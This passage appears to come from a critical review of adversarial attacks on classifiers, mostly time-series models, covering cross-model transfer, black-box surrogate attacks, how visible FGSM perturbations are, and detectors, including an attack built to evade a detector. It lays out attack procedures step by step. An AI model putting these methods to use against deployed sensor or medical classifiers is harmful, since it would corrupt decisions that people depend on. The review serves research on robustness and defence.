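Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear explanation to account for transfer between models. If adversarial examples fill broad regions, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly in a direction that increases the target model's loss to fool it. They also noticed that different models often put an adversarial example in the same wrong class. To explain this, they hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, whose weights change little when it is trained on different subsets of the data.

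"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial digits made on a deep maxout network against two other models, softmax regression and an RBF network. Among the digits that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When both models being compared erred, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network agreed with it 54.3% of the time. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second implies that about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network also fooled softmax regression, and about 29% fooled the RBF network.

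The higher agreement of softmax regression fits the hypothesis, since it is linear apart from its output layer. But 54.3% is also high for the RBF network, which was chosen because it is not linear. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and concluded that its behaviour has a strong linear component. A simpler explanation is that some digits look alike, so any reasonable classifier that misreads a 4 will often call it a 9. Comparing the models' mistakes on unperturbed digits would have shown how much agreement to expect from this resemblance alone.

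The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe could produce the same agreement even if the networks are not linear, because two networks can learn the same fragile pattern from the training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether averaging several networks would cancel their individual weaknesses. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights, the order of the training data and the units that training temporarily switched off. With a budget of 0.25, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples made with the whole ensemble's gradient and 87.9% of those made with a single member's gradient. One network out of twelve has little influence on the average, so the perturbation must have fooled most of the others too.

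Cross-model transfer was much weaker between an ordinary maxout network and the adversarially trained one:

| Network that supplied the gradient | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on examples made on the ordinary network than on its own. An attacker with access to its gradients could have used the other network's perturbations instead, so the 17.9% error rate on its own examples understates its vulnerability. The difference is small, but it is a sign of gradient masking, because the network's own gradient was less useful for finding adversarial examples than another network's.

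The same network's perturbations did more than twice as much damage to the ordinary network as to the network they were made on. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this for 36 image architectures, each trained with and without adversarial examples, and reports in its subtitle that robust models "become better attackers". Extra robustness may not make an already defended network a better attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) picked one surrogate from each tenth of a ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. It found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples fooled the other models, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 for nine attacks. But with only about ten surrogates, it could easily have missed a moderate relation.

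### From ResNet to FCN

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested an FCN on the UCR test series they had perturbed using ResNet. Averaged over the 85 datasets, the FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2 percentage points under FGSM and 42.8 under BIM. The FGSM drop was about 88% as large as the one on ResNet, and the BIM drop about 77% as large.

BIM was still significantly stronger, but its lead shrank from about 13 points on ResNet to less than 5 on FCN. FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM on only 4 datasets for ResNet, but on 17 for FCN. BIM's small steps can follow bends in ResNet's loss that FCN's loss does not share. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports the same pattern in malware detection, where FGSM kept more of its success than PGD when the target was a random forest.

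The average hides large differences between datasets. These are the accuracies of both networks on the same series:

| Dataset | ResNet, clean | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM | FCN, clean | FCN, FGSM | FCN, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wafer | 99.8% | 86.6% | 7.3% | 99.7% | 64.3% | 81.2% |
| Meat | 98.3% | 35.0% | 1.7% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 100% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
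| FordB | 91.1% | 27.8% | 14.3% | 88.2% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| ECG5000 | 93.5% | 76.1% | 36.4% | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

On wafer, FGSM examples made with ResNet's gradients lowered the FCN's accuracy more than ResNet's. This is probably because FGSM's full step carried many series past the region where BIM found ResNet vulnerable, while the FCN's loss did not start to fall at the same point. On ECG5000, BIM lowered ResNet's accuracy by 57.1 points and the FCN's by only 5.9. The two networks had almost the same clean accuracy on both datasets, so clean accuracy did not indicate how well the attack would transfer.

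As with ResNet, only the two-class datasets provide a check against random noise. The FCN's accuracy fell below 50% on 12 of the 31, compared with 19 for ResNet, which again suggests that the direction of the perturbation mattered. The attack may have been a little stronger than the averages indicate, because it used ResNet's predicted labels. When ResNet was wrong and the FCN was right, the perturbation moved the series away from ResNet's wrong label, which could increase the FCN's confidence in the right one.

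This test was easy for the attacker because the two networks have the same filter lengths and final layers, and both learned from the same training series. Baronov and colleagues recommend this kind of surrogate, trained on the target's training set and, ideally, with a similar architecture and settings. Someone outside the company that built the classifier would rarely have the training set or know the architecture and settings.

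### Training a copy of the target

An attacker who can submit series to the target can train a surrogate on its answers. Karim and colleagues did this for nearest-neighbour classifiers with dynamic time warping, which have no usable gradient of their own, and for FCNs. They used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the predictions of another model. In the black-box version, the attacker has only the predicted classes:

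1. Collect series that the target did not see in training. Karim and colleagues used half of each UCR test set, without its labels.
2. Submit each series to the target and record the predicted class.
3. Train a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, to reproduce these answers.
4. Use the student's input gradients to make adversarial examples, and submit them to the target.

For step 4, Karim and colleagues trained another network, a generator, that takes a series and the student's gradient and outputs an altered series. Its training balances staying close to the original against pushing the student towards a chosen class. Because they did not use FGSM, the simplest choice for this step, their results show that a distilled surrogate can work, but not how well FGSM would do with one.

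The generator also has no fixed limit on how much it can change a series, and some of its changes were large. Without clipping, FGSM with ε = 0.1 always produces a mean squared change of 0.01. In the black-box attack on FCNs, the mean squared change was 0.113 on the Car dataset and 0.269 on ChlorineConcentration. Typical changes were therefore about a third of a standard deviation on Car and about half of one on ChlorineConcentration.

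Karim and colleagues tested 42 sensor and medical datasets and describe all of them as susceptible, but they count a dataset as susceptible even if very few of its series change class. The black-box attack on FCNs produced three adversarial series on Car and four on ECG200. On Trace, most of the attacks produced none until the researchers changed the target class.

The attack that used the FCN's own gradients found significantly more adversarial series than any attack through a student. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, also training the student on class probabilities and correct labels made no significant difference (p = 0.19), which suggests that hiding the probabilities offers little protection. It is less clear which target had more adversarial series, because one passage says that black-box attacks found more for FCNs than for nearest-neighbour classifiers, while another says that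 FCNs had the fewest.

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the method to 18 datasets with several channels. They again found adversarial examples for both kinds of classifier on every dataset.

### Different kinds of model

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, did use FGSM against models without usable gradients. Their classifiers recognise activities such as walking and sitting from accelerometer data. They trained a small neural network and five other models on the same data, and made all the adversarial examples on the neural network. The table gives the share of examples that fooled each model, for data recorded in a laboratory (the UCI dataset) and in daily life (the Daily Log dataset):

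| Model | Laboratory, FGSM | Laboratory, BIM | Daily life, FGSM | Daily life, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (surrogate) | 94.8% | 99.8% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| Decision tree | 85.9% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.4% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Logistic regression | 86.6% | 84.1% | 73.1% | 54.9% |
| Random forest | 86.6% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 55.3% |
| Support vector machine | 85.9% | 84.8% | 70.7% | 52.1% |

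On the daily-life data, BIM fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did, but FGSM did better against all five of the other models. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, transferred far worse than either. On the laboratory data, it fooled the surrogate every time but the nearest-neighbour classifier only 7% of the time. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary is unlikely to cross another model's. FGSM always uses the full budget, which can be unnecessary or even harmful in a white-box attack but may help its examples transfer.

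These success rates are hard to apply to real sensors, however. The models received 45 statistical features computed from each window, and the attack changed those features directly. A real attacker would have to find sensor readings that produce the altered features. The budget was also very large, at 0.5 for features scaled to between −1 and 1, which is a quarter of the range.

### Different training data

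Sah and Ghasemzadeh also attacked convolutional networks that work on the raw readings. The surrogate and the target had the same architecture, but the surrogate learned from the laboratory data, recorded by a phone worn at the waist. The target learned from MHEALTH, a dataset from other people with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle. These are the success rates of FGSM, with readings again scaled to between −1 and 1:

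| Budget | Surrogate fooled | Target fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

Sharing an architecture was not enough for attacks to transfer. At a budget of 0.1, an attack that worked on three quarters of the surrogate's inputs had almost no effect on the target. A budget of 0.9 is nearly half of the full range. The figures near zero presumably exclude windows that the target already misclassified, since a network trained on different sensors would otherwise make more errors than that without any attack. None of the five methods produced a successful targeted attack on this target at any budget.

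Attacks can still transfer between models trained on different data. When the surrogate was trained on the daily-life data and the target on the laboratory data, attacks succeeded up to 82% of the time. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also tested transfer between sensor positions on the same people, and suggest that success depends on how close the sensors are. Attacks from the wrist to the chest succeeded up to about 90% of the time, and those from the chest to the ankle at most 40%. But attacks from the ankle to the wrist reached 98%, which does not fit that explanation.

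More recent evidence from electrocardiograms separates the effects of architecture and data. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, made a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every recording, using a convolutional network trained on the PTB-XL dataset. They compared it with a filtered version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary. Neither attack is FGSM, but both depend on the same kind of cross-model transfer. The fooling rates were:

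| Target | Target's dataset | SCAR | Filtered DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | PTB-XL | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| ResNet | PTB-XL | 58.1% | 16.6% |
| Convolution–transformer hybrid | PTB-XL | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| Convolutional network | CPSC2018 | 29.2% | 25.3% |
| Convolutional network | Chapman-Shaoxing | 35.4% | 31.1% |

For SCAR, changing the dataset lowered the fooling rate about as much as changing to the hybrid architecture. The two methods were almost equally effective on the surrogate but differed widely on ResNet, so one failed attack is not enough to judge a target. The table does not include a random perturbation of the same size, so it is unclear how much of a fooling rate around 30% comes from the perturbation's specific pattern.

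*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) made PGD examples on two surrogate transformers and used them to attack a third. Without a defence, the third model misclassified about 36% of the examples from either surrogate. That figure includes any errors it would have made on the clean signals.

Two preprints from 2026 suggest that tests with standard attacks may underestimate how well adversarial examples transfer between time-series models. Su and colleagues made perturbations on each of four forecasting models and tested them on the other three, where their attack increased the error by nearly twice as much as the next best method. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* reports that its attack transferred better than PGD between independently trained transformers,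 but cautions that the test was not fully black-box.

Even a strong iterated attack can fail almost completely on another model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested PGD on pairs of satellite images. The attack succeeded 88.1% of the time on the model that supplied the gradients and 4.4% of the time on the others. The highest rate between two different models was 26.6%, for a pair with the same type of encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the images. In the opposite direction, the attack succeeded 12.8% of the time. Similar encoders may have produced similar gradients, but the study did not measure how similar the gradients were.

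## Small in size but visible on a curve

An FGSM perturbation counts as small because it changes no value by more than ε. Papers often also call it imperceptible, which may mean that a person would not notice it or that a program would not detect it. Keeping every change within ε guarantees neither. For example, adding 1 to every value of a z-normalised series is ten times the change that ε = 0.1 allows, but the curve keeps its shape, so a person who looks only at the shape would notice nothing. A program that checks whether the mean is still 0 would flag the series. It would also flag most FGSM examples, although every change is within ε, because their upward and downward changes rarely cancel exactly.

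A perturbation is also easier to notice next to the original series. Papers tend to plot the original and the perturbed series together, while someone checking a sensor usually sees only one curve.

### Two levels and sudden jumps

Because FGSM normally moves every value by the full ε, its perturbation has only two levels, +ε and −ε. It jumps by 2ε wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbouring time stamps. The table applies two possible sign patterns to a smooth series of eight values, with a budget of 0.1:

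| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Signs change once | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Perturbed series | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Signs change at every step | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Perturbed series | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

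One sign change makes the curve drop by 0.15 between the fourth and fifth values, where the original rose by 0.05. In a longer series with a few sign changes, the perturbation would be a square wave. With a sign change at every step, the smooth arch becomes a zigzag.

Both perturbations have a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.28, so neither norm tells them apart. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, measure how sharply the curve bends instead:

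s(x) = sum of (x_{t−1} − 2x_t + x_{t+1})² / (T − 1)

A straight line scores 0, and a higher score means a rougher series. In the example, the single jump raises the score to 2.5 times the original score, and the zigzag raises it to 20 times the original score.

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes FGSM perturbations as mostly low-frequency, with square waves and abrupt shifts in level. Pialla and colleagues instead describe spikes and sawtooth patterns, which they attribute in BIM to clipping at −ε and +ε. FGSM can produce such patterns without clipping, because its single step sets every value of the perturbation to −ε or +ε. How often the gradient changes sign depends on the network and the series, so FGSM perturbations have no typical shape.

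How visible the perturbation is depends just as much on the original series. On a smooth curve, neighbouring values differ by less than 2ε, so a jump of 2ε between them can reverse the slope. In a recording where noise moves each reading by about 0.5, a jump of 0.2 is hard to see.

### Curves, photographs and the human eye

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) claims that people see perturbations far more easily in a time series than in an image. Gu and colleagues agree, and compare changing one value of a series to changing a whole row of pixels. This is plausible because a curve is a thin line on an empty background, while a photograph has texture that can hide noise. However, papers repeat the claim with much more confidence than the evidence supports.

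*TSFool* illustrates the claim with one photograph and one heartbeat. In each, an attack changed a single value by 37.72%. The altered pixel is hard to find, while the altered reading makes an obvious spike. Wang and colleagues call this a toy case. The comparison is also lopsided, because a photograph at the usual input size for that network has about 50,000 pixels, while a heartbeat in the ECG200 dataset has 96 values. We also can't infer much about FGSM from it, because FGSM changes every value a little.

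The appendix to *TSFool* (2022) reports two tasks with 65 volunteers, again using ECG200. In the first, volunteers saw seven series altered by the TSFool attack, each plotted against its original class and against the class the network had predicted, and chose the better fit. The original class received 258 of 455 votes (57%) and the wrong class 164 (36%). In the second, they compared the TSFool and PGD versions of the same series, and 87% of the votes went to TSFool. PGD's default budget in these experiments was 0.3, three times the usual 0.1, which made its changes easier to see.

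In both tasks, volunteers judged whether a series looked like a member of its class. They were not asked whether anyone had tampered with it, and they judged no photographs. Their answers support the claim that some attacks fit in better than others, but do not establish whether attacks are easier to see on curves than in images. In a direct test, people would view single curves and photographs, some clean, some attacked and some with random noise of the same size, and identify the ones an attacker had altered.

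The volunteers' answers were meant to validate a measure called the camouflage coefficient. It divides the distance between the perturbed series and the centre of its original class by the distance to the centre of the predicted class, after scaling each distance by how spread out the class is. A value above 1 means the series is closer to the wrong class. Over ten UCR datasets, FGSM averaged 1.08 and TSFool 0.81. But a transfer attack averaged 1.20 with perturbations only about a fifth as large as FGSM's, so a high coefficient does not necessarily mean a large or visible change. A series that started near the wrong class can have a high coefficient after only a small change.

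In some published plots, though, the change is hard to see. Tariq and colleagues, who attacked the satellite monitor, overlaid the original, FGSM and PGD versions of a series and found them largely indistinguishable to the naked eye. The scale of the plot may explain part of the disagreement. If a plot is 10 cm tall and its axis covers 4 units, a change of 0.1 moves the curve by 2.5 mm. If one spike stretches the axis to 20 units, the same change moves the curve by 0.5 mm, about the width of the line.

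Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, argue that time series are easier to corrupt because people find them hard to interpret. Most people know what a stop sign should look like, but few know whether a ripple belongs in the spectrum of a beef sample. A person could therefore see a change more easily on a curve than in an image and still be less likely to recognize it as wrong.

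### Smoother changes and faster ones

Pialla and colleagues developed the smooth gradient method (SGM) to avoid sawtooth patterns. For a perturbation r, it minimises

−μ · D(f(x), f(x + r)) + α · ‖r‖₂ + λ · (|r₁ − r₂| + … + |r_{T−1} − r_T|)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move, so the first term rewards a successful attack. The second keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring values. In the eight-value example, the sum in the third term is 1.4 for the zigzag and 0.2 for the single jump. It would also be 0.2 for a gradual slope from +0.1 to −0.1. The penalty therefore discourages zigzags, but it would have to square the differences to favour a gentle slope over a sudden step.

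SGM produced the smoothest series of five methods on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, and BIM produced the roughest. But on almost every dataset, SGM fooled InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, less often than the same attack without the smoothness penalty. On the Beef and Car datasets, raising λ steadily reduced the number of successes. SGM did about as well as BIM overall, but it has no fixed limit on how far a single value can move, so the two did not have the same perturbation budget.

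To judge visibility, Pialla and colleagues plotted one series from the Beef dataset under each attack. SGM's perturbation was the only one they could not see, although it had the largest Euclidean norm. This is their own impression of a single series, but it is a reason not to treat a smaller norm as proof of better concealment.

That problem affects the main result for SFAttack, the method of Gu and colleagues. They report perturbations with a Euclidean norm about 17.4% smaller than those of competing attacks, at comparable success rates, on three classifiers. The attack works as follows:

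1. For each class, find the shapelet, the short stretch of a series that best separates the classes.
2. Compute the gradient for a similar but wrong class, and scale it so that changes outside the shapelet have a tenth of the Euclidean norm of those inside it.
3. Split the perturbation into slow and fast waves with a discrete cosine transform, and remove the slow ones.
4. Rescale what remains to its earlier Euclidean norm, add a small step of it to the series, and repeat from step 2.

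Concentrating the perturbation on the shapelet makes sense if the network relies on the shapelet. Gu and colleagues present a theorem that changes inside the shapelet raise the loss more than equally large changes outside it. But the shapelet comes from the data, not from the network. If the Euclidean norm of a change is limited to ε, the most it can raise the loss, to first order, is ε times the norm of the gradient over the segment being changed. The theorem therefore holds only where the gradient norm is larger inside the shapelet than outside.

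Removing the slow waves from the gradient and rescaling the rest can only reduce the rise in the linearised loss, because the full gradient gives the largest rise under a Euclidean limit. The smaller perturbations probably come from another part of the method, such as aiming at a similar class.

They also present a theorem that a step along the gradient contains less low-frequency change than an FGSM step of equal Euclidean norm. This can't be true for every gradient. For the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1), the FGSM step is proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1), which averages 0. The gradient step has a positive average, and the average is the lowest-frequency component.

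SGM and SFAttack are based on opposite assumptions about what people notice. Pialla and colleagues suppress rapid changes because they look like a sawtooth, while Gu and colleagues keep them because they look like noise. Each could be right for different data, since a slow drift would be less obvious than a fast ripple on a smooth spectrum, but more obvious on a noisy engine recording. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to choose the perturbation's shape to suit the series, which FGSM cannot do.

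TSFool, designed for recurrent networks, works differently. It looks for a series that the network misclassifies even though the series resembles others in its class. It then moves a similar, correctly classified series towards that one until the prediction is about to change, and adds a little noise to push it over the decision boundary. When TSFool had to attack every test series, as the other methods did, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 72% for FGSM. By the measure in *TSFool*, the method's perturbations were 10.7% of the data's range and FGSM's were 37.1%. FGSM's default budget was 0.3 here too, so a smaller budget would have narrowed this gap. Unlike FGSM, TSFool depends on finding suitable mistakes by the network.

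A perturbation could change a series' true class even if nobody notices it. Pialla and colleagues checked for this on about twenty datasets, using a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping to estimate the true classes. On most of the datasets, the classifier gave most series the same class before and after the attack. On EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, it put every perturbed series in a single class, and they conclude that the true classes had changed. It seems unlikely that small changes would turn every class into the same one. All three datasets joined the archive in 2018, when it began to supply raw values, so a difference in scale between the perturbed and original series could also explain the result.

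### Programs that look for attacks

Pialla and colleagues also trained a small FCN to tell perturbed series from clean ones. Half of the series were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector reached 61.99% for BIM and 54.53% for SGM, so SGM's smoother changes were also harder for a program to spot. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector. The low accuracy on BIM is surprising if its patterns are as easy to see as the paper suggests. Many UCR datasets are small, so the detector may have had too few examples to learn from, or the patterns may be less common than the plotted examples imply.

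Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tried to make the perturbation easier for a program to detect. They turned each series into a recurrence plot, a square image in which the brightness at position (t, u) is the absolute difference between the values at times t and u. This difference stays the same if FGSM moves both values in the same direction, but can change by up to 2ε if it moves them in opposite directions. The perturbation therefore leaves small blemishes across the image.

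Their program makes two more copies of the image, using operations that remove or enlarge small specks, such as the blemishes left by an attack. These operations should change a clean image little. The program summarises each of the three images with two numbers and compares all six with the numbers for clean series. It needs no attacked series for training, so a defender who has never seen an attack can use it.

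They tested it on FGSM and BIM versions of all 85 datasets in the older UCR archive. It ranked significantly above random guessing and a detector from 2020. They give rankings instead of accuracies for the new method, and report that the 2020 detector reached up to 97% on individual datasets. That figure is a maximum, so it does not conflict with Pialla and colleagues' much lower average.

These tests make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because at least half of the series were adversarial. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar set their detector to flag about a tenth of the clean training series as outliers. If it also flagged a tenth of clean series in a system where one series in a thousand was adversarial, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

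Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, drop that assumption. They first trained a detector on clean series and strong iFGSM examples, then weakened the attack by 20% at a time until the detector's accuracy fell to 90%. The new attack repeats the sign step with a combined loss:

x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓ[J(x, y) − α · log D(x)])

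D(x) is the detector's estimated probability that the series was attacked, and ε here is the size of one step. The attack raises the classifier's loss while lowering D(x), and α sets the detector's weight. A variant combines the two goals through a harmonic mean, so it doesn't need α.

The averages below cover six UCR datasets and four architectures. Efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score under attack, and concealability is 1 minus the detector's F1 score, so higher values are better for the attacker.

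| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| iFGSM with the detector's loss added | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| iFGSM with a harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

Adding the detector's loss lowered the attack's efficiency by about 0.12 and almost quadrupled its concealability. But Sokerin and colleagues measured concealability with the same detector whose gradients the attack had used. The detector is a neural network, usually of the same type as the classifier, so it is also vulnerable to gradient attacks. The result is strong evidence against relying on a detector that the attacker can copy, but it does not show that another detector, or a person, would miss the change.

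They also chose the best settings for each attack using the same score they reported, which probably makes all the methods look better than they are. Their iFGSM, as printed, has no clipping, so 40 steps of 0.03 could move a reading by up to 1.2. An attack that evades the detector may therefore far exceed a budget of 0.1.

The detector helped much less with SimBA, an attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that random changes leave no regular pattern for the detector to learn. Off-the-shelf anomaly detectors have trouble even with gradient attacks. In the experiments for *TSFool*, four such detectors found 49% to 71% of the PGD examples, but only 18% to 28% of the series they flagged were adversarial. The same detectors found 8% to 32% of the TSFool examples.

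### The same line with different timing

Handwriting on a tablet is a time series of pen positions, and people can easily judge the drawing it produces. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, attacked recognisers for digits, letters and Chinese characters. With coordinates scaled to between −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, FGSM shifts every point of a digit diagonally by 0.14. In a 50-point stroke 4 units long, neighbouring points are only about 0.08 apart, so shifting them in different directions makes the line visibly jitter.

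Their alternative leaves most points where they are and changes the timing. It adds a point halfway between two neighbours where the network's attention is low, deletes one where it is high, and repeats this until the prediction changes or it reaches its limit on attempts. For example, suppose a pen moves along a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 0.5 and deleting 2 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 4. The drawn line is identical, but the third value has changed from 2 to 1. That exceeds a max-norm budget of 0.1, even though FGSM's visible change stays within it.

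On digits, these were the accuracies of the network that supplied the gradients and of two others that received the same examples:

| Attack | Convolutional network (surrogate) | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| FGSM | 73.8% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Changed timing | 25.5% | 70.2% | 68.8% |

BIM did more damage to the surrogate, but the changed timing transferred much better. The edits are sometimes visible, because deleting a point at a bend cuts the corner. The edited digits averaged 0.746 against the originals on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. Tamura and colleagues leave a test with human readers to future work, so the claim that the edited handwriting looks more natural rests on such measures and their own examples.

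### Recordings that nobody looks at

Visible changes matter only if someone looks at the series before the system acts on it. Many classifiers are used so that people don't have to do this. If a company receives 100,000 series a day, checking each one for ten seconds would take about 278 hours. Even a crude square wave would reach the classifier unseen there. A person might find it later, when investigating a fault or a disputed bill, but only after the attack had taken effect.

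People may miss a visible change to a curve when a machine reads the data for them. Operators of the satellite monitor that Tariq and colleagues attacked would notice the constant alarm, but they might not look at the readings that caused it. The same could happen in the coffee example of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues if a machine sorts the beans by their spectrum and no one looks at the plots.

However, if no one inspects the data, an attacker has less reason to keep the perturbation small. A budget of 0.1 then needs a different justification, such as a physical limit on how far the attacker can disturb the sensor. A program could still check for signs of the attack that a tired inspector would miss. On naturally smooth data, a limit on the roughness score would catch the zigzag in the eight-value example, at least until the attacker learned of the limit and added it to the loss.
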